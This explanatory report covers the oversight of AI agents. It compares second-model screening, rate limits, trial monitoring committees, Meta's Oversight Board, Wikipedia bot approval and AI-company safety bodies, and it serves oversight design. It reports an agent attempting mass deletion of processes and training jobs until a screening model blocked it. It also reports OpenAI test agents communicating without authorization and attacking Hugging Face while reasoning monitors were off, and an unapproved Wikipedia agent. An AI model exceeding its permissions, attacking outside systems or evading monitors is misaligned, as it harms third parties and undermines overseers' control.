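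An operator might buy the second model from another company so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, finding that models from the same developer were more likely to give the same wrong answer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable, so the benefit of a second model could shrink.

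In Hossain and colleagues' tests, combining leading models with smaller ones made errors more independent, but the smaller models were also less accurate. On the 400 cases, a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On 300 safety cases, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading models. An operator could test candidate models on the same known harmful actions to see which ones miss different cases, rather than assume that models from different brands do.

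A screening model can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Anthropic's screening model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is related to the agents whose actions it judged. Hiding the agent's explanations from the screening model prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if both misinterpret a request in the same way. For example, both could take a request for a cheap filter to mean that the user would welcome a subscription discount.

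Even an independent second model would not make reviewers more attentive. If they still approved 40% of the harmful actions they saw, the share of all harmful actions that passed would fall only from 50% to 42%. The second model would also raise its own false alarms, so the company would need up to twice as many reviewers.

### Ways to need fewer reviews

Sending the flagged actions to users would solve the staffing problem. Under the original assumptions, each user would get a request about once every 12 days, which is too rare to cause much fatigue. But Ana would see a harmful request only about once every 20 months, so she might get used to approving whatever she is sent. Trained staff could handle the few large or unusual payments.

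Making an action reversible can remove the need to review it beforehand. Anthropic exempts edits to project files from screening partly because programmers can undo them. An assistant could move emails to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, or prefer shops that accept returns. This works only if someone notices a mistake while it can still be undone. Ana learned of her subscription after three months, when a 30-day right to cancel would have expired.

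Limits on spending and speed restrict the damage from a mistake even when nobody notices it in time. *Agent-Native Applications* describes software that enforces such limits outside the agent. In one example, a job is limited to $1, three minutes and 40 calls to a language model. In 75 other trials, the designers showed agents tools that the agents had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions, and the software refused them all. The designers don't present this as a security test, but it illustrates that software can enforce a clear boundary without relying on the judgement of a reviewer or a second AI model.

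An operator needs limits for the whole system as well as for each user. A limit of $50 per user per day still allows a fault to cost a million users a total of $50 million in a day. The company could also limit the assistant to starting 500 subscriptions an hour with any one seller. That would contain a sudden failure, but the roughly 70 unwanted subscriptions a day in the earlier example would be too few to trigger the limit.

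Speed limits are particularly useful against mass actions. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the screening model blocked it. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have prevented most of the damage even if the model had missed the attempt, though it would slow down legitimate clean-up work.

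The company could also delay risky actions. If the assistant holds every payment to a new seller until the next morning, reviewers can work through the backlog after a busy evening, and Ana has time to change her mind. Reviewers can check urgent requests first, such as a fare that expires at noon, and leave a water filter for later. Slowing everything down is much less practical, because 113 reviewers could check every action only if each user were limited to one action every 12 days.

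The company could also launch more slowly. If it first offers subscriptions to 1% of its users, the fault affects about 65 people in three months instead of 6,500. The trial has to last three months because most users won't complain until the second filter arrives.

These measures cost less than thousands of reviewers, but they make the product less convenient, and a company under pressure may prefer to reduce review. The company He and colleagues studied kept up with its growing output by letting more changes through without human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

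## Committees that already supervise running systems

When reviewers can't read everything, someone has to decide which actions may go ahead unread, and then check whether those decisions were sound. Standing groups already do similar work in clinical trials, on Meta's social networks and on Wikipedia.

| | Data monitoring committee (clinical trials) | Oversight Board (Meta) | Bot Approvals Group (Wikipedia) |
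|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The results so far for each group of patients | Posts that users or Meta refer to it, and what Meta tells it | A description of a program's task, and its trial edits |
| How often it meets | At planned intervals, often every six months | Throughout the year, case by case | Members handle requests online as they arrive |
| What it can do | Advise the sponsor to stop or change the trial | Order Meta to restore or remove a post, and recommend new policies | Approve a task, refuse it or withdraw approval |
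| How fast this takes effect | Days to weeks | Up to 90 days for an ordinary ruling, then a week for Meta to act | Days to months for an approval, but an administrator can block a program at once |

### Experts who see the results early

A clinical trial gives some patients a new treatment and others a placebo or the usual treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. A large trial can run for years, and if the treatment is killing people, someone has to find out before the trial ends. The sponsor (the company or agency behind the trial) therefore sets up a data monitoring committee, made up mostly of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the treatment. They see the results so far for each group, discuss them in private, and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without revealing the figures.

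The sponsor agrees not to see these results because it might act on them. A company whose drug was doing slightly worse than the placebo halfway through the trial could switch to a measure of success that made the drug look better. Doctors who knew that the drug was doing better might refuse to enrol patients who could end up with the placebo, and the trial would never finish.

In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by a US government institute, tested whether this saved lives. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The committee monitoring the trial recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute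 did so in April 1989.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. Among 20 patients on the drugs, one or two would have died in those ten months, and perhaps one would have died without them. But the doctor could see the irregular heartbeats disappear.

### Why the committee fixes its stopping rule in advance

Trial statisticians often express the difference between two groups as a number called z, which is that difference divided by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If a treatment has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

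That 5% applies to a single look at the data. A committee that looks five times, and stops whenever z passes 1.96, has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a treatment that does nothing. (Five unrelated tests would give 23%, but each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.)

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution in 1979. For five equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look k only if z is further from zero than

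2.04 × √(5/k).

This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The limit is very strict at first, when there is little data and chance can produce large gaps, but is close to the ordinary 1.96 by the last look.

An oversight committee could use the same rule. Suppose the operator of Ana's assistant tests a new purchase prompt by showing it to half of the users in a trial, and the committee looks at the results after every 100,000 purchases in each group. The old prompt produces one unwanted subscription per 2,000 purchases. For rare events in groups of equal size, z is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum, so the committee would stop the trial at these points:

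| Look | Limit for z | Unwanted subscriptions so far, old prompt | Number under the new prompt that would stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 50 | 108 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 100 | 152 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 150 | 200 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 200 | 249 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 250 | 298 |

With the ordinary limit of 1.96, 72 cases against 50 would have been enough at the first look.

The committee has to choose the limits before it sees any results. Otherwise a company that earns a commission on subscriptions can keep asking for another month of data, and a nervous committee can stop whenever a result alarms it. People also find it easier to agree on a fair limit when nobody knows whom it will favour.

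Strict early limits make more sense for benefits than for harms. The deaths in the heart trial give a z of about 3.9, which wouldn't have crossed the limit at the first of five looks. Many trials therefore set a looser limit for harm and accept more false alarms. An oversight committee could do the same, since wrongly delaying a prompt does much less harm than letting a harmful one run. Trial committees also treat the limits as guides, and weigh side effects and results from other trials before making a recommendation.

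A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad rule. In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after an interim analysis found them unlikely to succeed. The analysis pooled the two trials on the assumption that the drug would work about equally well in both. In October, Biogen announced different results from a larger set of data. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on the placebo, while the other trial had shown no benefit.

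Biogen applied for approval anyway. Ten of the eleven outside experts who advised the US drug regulator voted that the one favourable trial wasn't enough, and the eleventh was uncertain. The regulator approved the drug in June 2021, relying on evidence that it removes a protein from the brain, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Both trials had ended early, so nobody could finish them to settle the dispute. An AI oversight committee takes a similar risk when it halts a feature, because the complaints will stop and the committee may never learn whether the feature caused them.

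### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In each case, it asks whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed whether the Board could be a model for overseeing AI on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and one of the Board's 20 members, said that it was born out of "utter crisis". Meta was then under attack over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the part its policies may have played in the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

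Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer within 60 days but can reject. For example, in January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech that appeared on Facebook. In June, the Board ordered Meta to take the video down. Meta complied, though Yoshino recalled that members had waited anxiously because Hun Sen could have thrown Facebook out of the country. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta refused.

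The Board decides very few cases. In 2021, users sent it more than a million appeals and it decided 20 cases. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, guessed on the podcast that it takes one case in 100,000, "if that". *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) counts more than 200 decisions, or about 36 a year since the first rulings in January 2021.

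The rules of Meta's Oversight Board allow 90 days for an ordinary case. An expedited review for emergencies can take from 48 hours to 30 days. Even so, the Hun Sen video stayed online for more than five months.

Meta funds the Oversight Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The extra funding goes into a trust, and the Board hasn't disclosed the amount. At 36 decisions a year, $30 million is over $800,000 per decision, though it also pays for the Board's recommendations and other work.

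A body built for volume can handle far more cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the European Union, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and more than half were eligible. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. That figure can't be used as an error rate for platforms in general, because people are less likely to appeal decisions they think were fair. Under EU law, platforms don't have to accept the centre's decisions.

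### How far Meta follows the recommendations

There are several published figures for Meta's compliance, and they measure different things:

- The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74% of 317 recommendations. This covers those that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it was already following.
- Yoshino and Lemos give roughly 75% of more than 300, which Meta has adopted "either whole or in part" by the Board's count.
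- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to explore.

Meta also decides when a recommendation is complete. The Board asked it to make sure that its Content Library, a tool for researchers, was as good as the older tool it replaced. The Board proposed testing this with a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work. In its appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta cites improvements to the tool and talks with users but mentions no survey. It marks the recommendation "complete" while also calling it partially implemented. The same appendix marks as complete a 2021 request for figures on account restrictions by region and country, citing reports that cover EU member states.

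Other recommendations have had clear effects. Meta began to label manipulated media after the Board raised the problem in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company also followed the Board's guidance to improve the notices it sends when it removes content after a government report. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

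Yoshino told Frazier and Klonick that he had insisted on binding powers before he joined, but now thinks the recommendations have mattered more. Many rulings correct obvious mistakes that Meta would have reversed if anyone senior had looked. In one case, a post used a picture of a curtain with a caption about hanging to tell transgender people to kill themselves. The ruling removed that post, but the Board's questions about whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise coded abuse could affect thousands of others.

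Like Meta's Oversight Board, an AI oversight committee would do more good by changing a rule than by refunding one customer. But the board can only recommend rule changes, while its decisions on individual posts are binding.

### The case for similar boards over AI

Several members of the Board argued in 2026 that AI companies should have similar bodies. Yoshino and Lemos would also accept new laws, but think that legislators alone are too slow to keep up with the technology. They want overseers who are independent of the company and come from many parts of the world. The overseers would apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and publish their decisions and reasons. Yoshino and Lemos also set practical minimums, including funding that the company can't take back and fixed terms during which it can remove members only for good cause.

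Suzanne Nossel, another member, argues from the user's position in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She praises Anthropic for publishing the constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, but objects that it gives users no rights and no way to appeal. If Claude refuses a political question, for instance, she thinks it should be able to explain why, and whether a less restrictive answer was possible. She wants users to have notice of decisions that affect them, explanations, and a way to contest harmful answers or patterns of error.

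In September, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) drew on Nossel's time at the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On 1 October, the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

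These writers have first-hand knowledge of the work, but they also belong to an organisation that is looking for new clients. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by July 2026. The article also reports that, in its first research outside social media, the Board asked ten AI models about political criticism and found that they were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. The Board had no formal way to make any of the developers respond.

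### Reach, speed and dependence

Critics of the Board often point out that it hears almost none of the people who appeal. Klonick considers this criticism misguided, because Meta readily corrects simple errors and the Board's value lies in its recommendations. That is a fair defence of a body that sets precedents, but the 99,999 in every 100,000 people whose appeals it doesn't hear still need somewhere to complain. An AI company would therefore need a complaints service as well as a committee.

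Speed is a harder problem, because social media posts do much of their damage in the first hours and an AI agent can finish a harmful job in seconds. If the committee overseeing Ana's assistant took 90 days to decide on the subscription rule, about 6,300 more users would get an unwanted subscription. If it took 30 days, the Board's limit for an emergency, about 2,100 would.

The sharpest criticism of the Oversight Board is that it depends on Meta. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes and relax its rules on content about immigrants and LGBT people. Meta hadn't consulted the Board, whose co-chair called the changes a surprise. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 groups and advocates then asked the members to resign together, arguing that the Board "has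 no real power". The Board answered that it would study the changes and continue to issue binding decisions. That November, it accepted Meta's request for advice on extending the company's version of Community Notes beyond the United States.

Meta kept its promise to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it also changed the policies behind those posts without consulting the board, which the arrangement did not forbid. A company could bypass a committee for an AI system in the same way if the charter let the committee rule on individual purchases but not on the launch of a new model. To prevent this, the charter would have to list the changes that need the committee's opinion beforehand, and the company would have to agree to wait for that opinion.

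A board may also protect a company from regulation by making it look responsible. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence of this, and that the Board hadn't slowed the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large platforms. The passage of one law is modest evidence against the concern, because nobody knows which other laws lawmakers would have proposed without the Board. Yoshino also argued that the Board should be compared with having no board at all, since its "keyhole" view of Meta is more than any other outsider has.

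Yoshino said that if the Board were starting today, Meta shouldn't be its only funder. He had approached other companies, but they repeatedly turned him down. Some may not have wanted to join a body associated with Meta, and all of them could read its published opinions for free. Companies that share the cost from the start would avoid both problems, but he doubts that AI companies will act before a crisis forces them to. He would also prefer several boards, so that no single one has too much power. Just Security published a broader version of this idea, in which oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users act as checks on AI companies.

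### Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group

Volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia have supervised bots, programs that edit pages by themselves, for about two decades. A bot might repair broken links, for instance. Its operator must first describe the task in a public request. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, who are experienced volunteers, discuss the request with anyone interested, then usually allow a short trial of perhaps 50 edits. They check the results and approve the bot for that task only. An operator who wants the bot to do something else must apply again.

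A trial of this size finds only common faults. Fifty good edits in a row are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Wikipedia relies on its editors to find the rest. Every edit appears in a public history, and anyone can undo it. Editors report faults to the operator or the group. If the bot is doing damage, an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) can block it immediately, before any discussion. The bot policy also asks operators to limit their bots to roughly one edit every ten seconds for tasks that aren't urgent, so that a faulty bot can't damage thousands of pages in the first few minutes.

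In March 2026, an AI agent with the account name TomWikiAssist began to research and write Wikipedia articles by itself, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), which names the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. Nobody had asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission. The agent's subjects included scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

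ForkLog reports that a volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed the account after it had published several articles and asked about it. The agent replied that it was an AI. Another volunteer, Chaotic Enby, then blocked it for running as an unregistered bot. According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote on its own blog that the block followed Wikipedia's policies, because it hadn't applied for approval. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that it also published several posts complaining about its treatment, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* adds that it filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

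The emergency power worked, but the approval group played no part in it, partly because bot approval depends on operators coming forward. Chaotic Enby told reporters that Wikipedia had been lucky that this bot operated openly, since others try to hide. A company can avoid this weakness with its own assistant, which can't act without the company's software, but a shop or bank can't avoid it when strangers' agents send it requests.

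Approval would have been difficult even if Jacobs had applied. The group can test whether a program repairs links correctly, because the task is clearly described and the 51st edit will resemble the first 50. An agent that picks its own subjects has no fixed task, so the group could learn little from a trial about the agent's next article. Wikipedia has since adopted stricter rules on AI-written text, with two exemptions, and Gizmodo notes that TomWikiAssist would have qualified for neither.

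Volunteers had to read and discuss the conduct complaint, and an agent can write complaints much faster than people can answer them. A committee that accepts appeals from AI agents might need to limit how many each operator can file.

### What an AI committee could borrow

The three bodies are useful for decisions that affect many cases. A data monitoring committee compares rates of harm that no single doctor could see. The Oversight Board publishes reasons that apply beyond the post in question. In the same way, a committee that explained why subscriptions need approval would also have settled the matter for gym memberships and free trials that turn into paid plans. The Bot Approvals Group decides which tasks a program may do.

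None of these committees is suited to stopping a single harmful act in time. Where the arrangement works well, someone else can stop it. A doctor can take a patient off a trial drug the same day without asking the committee. A Wikipedia administrator can block a bot within minutes of a report. Meta's own staff can remove a post at any hour, but they work for the company whose judgement is in question.

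For the shopping assistant, this suggests letting an engineer on duty pause a feature at once and having the committee decide within a few days whether it may return. If the engineer paused subscriptions within an hour of recognising the fault, only about three people would be harmed in that hour. But the engineer works for the company and may hesitate to switch off something profitable on a Saturday night, so the company could also let an on-call committee member order the pause. Some pauses would be mistakes, and a million users would lose a feature for a few hours. That is tolerable for subscriptions but less so for an assistant that orders someone's medicine.

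The company could also borrow the practice of hiding interim results from the people who might act on them, but only for planned tests. During a trial of a new prompt, an outside statistician could hold the results until the committee had met. The company can't hide routine data on sales, complaints and crashes from its staff, who need it to run the service.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

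A stopping rule works well in a trial because everyone agrees beforehand on one main outcome, such as death within two years, and nobody disputes whether a patient has died. But a general assistant can waste money, leak a secret, delete a file, offend a colleague or give bad medical advice, and each of these would need its own count.

False alarms become a problem again when a committee tracks more counts. If it tracks 20 unrelated kinds of harm, each with a rule that has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The committee could lower each rule's chance of a false alarm to 0.25%, but real harms would then take longer to detect. For example, if the committee checks the data only once and the old prompt led to 250 unwanted subscriptions, the new prompt would have to lead to 323 to trigger the rule, instead of 296.

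Some trials combine several outcomes into one index. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of hormone treatment after the menopause, used an index that included heart disease, strokes, several cancers and hip fractures. Its committee recommended stopping one part of the study in 2002 because breast cancers had passed their limit and the index also suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. The investigators could combine these outcomes because all of them were serious illnesses or deaths. An index for an assistant would have to weigh hours saved against leaked emails, and users would disagree about how much each should count. They would also disagree about which outcomes to include, since some people who got a second filter would be glad to have it.

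A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, while a company may update its assistant every few weeks. The version that produced the first results might no longer exist by the third review of the data.

These difficulties are smaller for a single feature that the company can leave unchanged for a few months. For subscriptions, the committee could choose one measure, such as the share of subscriptions that users cancel within a week of the second delivery, and set a limit before launch. This rule wouldn't detect a leaked email, so the committee would still have to rely on complaints and random checks for everything else the assistant does.

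## Oversight bodies at AI companies and the incidents of 2026

Some AI companies already have standing bodies to oversee safety, and others promised in 2026 to create them. In the same year, agents from several companies got into other organisations' computers without permission. The dates of these incidents give a rough idea of how long people took to notice and act, and whether an oversight body was involved.

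| | What it can do | Who belongs to it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safety measures, including halting a release | Part-time members of the nonprofit's board | Safety practices across OpenAI, but with no known staff of its own |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint company directors | Trustees with one-year terms | Unclear, because its governing agreement isn't public |
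| Committees promised in the White House accord | Oversee auditors and safety teams | Independent members | Auditors' findings and the company's response |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Investigate and report | Staff of four outside organisations | Models, records and employees that OpenAI approves |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff at two advocacy groups, examines how well OpenAI has honored them. The groups are not neutral, since they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, but they credit OpenAI where they think it has complied.

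The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, reviews how OpenAI develops and releases AI models and can require safety measures, up to halting a release. On safety questions, the company's own directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said then that it was concerned with the whole range of safety problems in widely used AI, not only catastrophes.

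In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice. He said it had also delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. However, Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee used them, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented serious harm or only allowed more time for paperwork.

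OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out the committee's powers either. The committee has a right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase that could cover every risky test or only the launch of a new product.

The committee also seems short of time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. Five members each working one day a week would equal one full-time employee overseeing all of OpenAI.

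In September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These members could therefore help plan a launch as company directors and then review its safety for the nonprofit. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. The agreement with the attorneys general required a second director besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit.

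The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the committee. He will be a nonvoting observer on the company's board, which seems to meet the requirement. He may help the committee better judge what the company tells it, but he can't assess problems that the committee doesn't hear about.

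### Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly, by appointing members of the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos report that its appointees now hold a majority. A majority of directors can overrule a chief executive, so the trust could become very powerful in a dispute. But it would still depend on its appointees to find out about a dangerous model and to act against the managers they work with every month.

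Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but object that it operates almost entirely out of public view. Shareholders can override its decisions in ways that outsiders don't understand well. Its trustees serve for one year, which leaves them little time to learn how the company works. Meta's Oversight Board, to which Yoshino and Lemos belong, publishes its reasons, so outsiders can at least criticise them.

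On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) summarises its terms. Each company will have an independent committee, within its board or alongside it, to oversee its auditors and safety teams. Outside experts will assess the company's controls, and the company will monitor its models during training and after release. Another unit will check that the monitoring works. The accord is voluntary, though its measures could later become law.

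The companies' existing bodies may already do some of this work. OpenAI's committee, for example, sits on the nonprofit's board and can halt releases, a power that Report's summary of the accord doesn't mention. A committee that only receives auditors' findings would be weaker.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could claim to have kept its promise whether it gave a team of specialists three months to attack its controls or had the firm that designed the controls check two of them. Desai's objection is a good one, even though she runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

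### What the law adds

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. A company can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise. But a required audit can also be narrow, so Desai's questions about the auditor's qualifications, independence and access still apply. An annual audit could mostly describe models that the company has already replaced.

Under a California law, SB 53, a developer can already face penalties for breaking its own published safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models used inside the company as well as those it releases. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers this a weaker version that applies largely to models in outside use. If so, the rules that carry penalties are weakest during testing and training, where OpenAI's most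 serious known incident began.

### The promise of employee-like access

A committee that meets part-time needs someone to look at the details. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside an AI company, could fill that role. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

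Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published an open letter asking all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators. The letter has over 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On 22 September, OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole, since early publication could help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because it would mainly help the managers.

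On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the access agreed, which is narrower than it had proposed |
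| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff can examine a handful of models, those models' unedited reasoning, and many records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

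These terms leave Transluce some ways to expose a restriction. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the public version, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the whole report. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. The committee therefore gets information from outside the company, but only on subjects OpenAI has agreed to.

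Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells an assessor over lunch that her team ignored an alarm, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

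### Objections to the assessors' terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' remits were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her and reports that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

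Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation controls so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who is more favourable, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work it didn't have to commission, but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

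OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, which calls for much less than employee-like access.

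A company can restrict access in good faith, because Slack messages contain trade secrets and employees' private affairs, and each additional person with access could leak them. But a model's records may not show that an employee noticed a problem and a manager dismissed it. An assessor would need internal messages or frank conversations to discover that.

Outside evaluators had faced similar limits before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the safeguards in the final version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own tests showed that the safeguards worked.

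### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The main dates, most of which Not For Private Gain compiled from public disclosures and news reports, are:

- **12 May:** Agents begin to exchange messages without authorisation. A team at OpenAI notices that month but doesn't understand the significance.
- **27 June:** Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping the test "was not required".
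- **4 July:** Agents crash an internal server.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair.
- **11–13 July:** Agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces this publicly.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and did so only after the victim had gone public. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available. The other was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). But the incident took place in testing, so no ordinary user was watching or could refuse an action.

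OpenAI's staff had about two months' notice that agents were communicating and two weeks' notice of suspicious activity in the test, but they misread these signs and let the work continue. Even a committee that needed several days to meet could have stopped the test in the two weeks after 27 June, if someone had told it and if it had authority over tests.

Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier problems or whether the committee had any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

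Monitoring software might have interpreted the signs better, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI believes the safeguards it then used for public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI's agents had weaker safeguards in the laboratory than in public products. Developers have a reason to remove some safeguards, because a test of how well a model can hack is useless if software blocks every attempt. But a monitor could watch such a test and alert people without blocking the model's answers.

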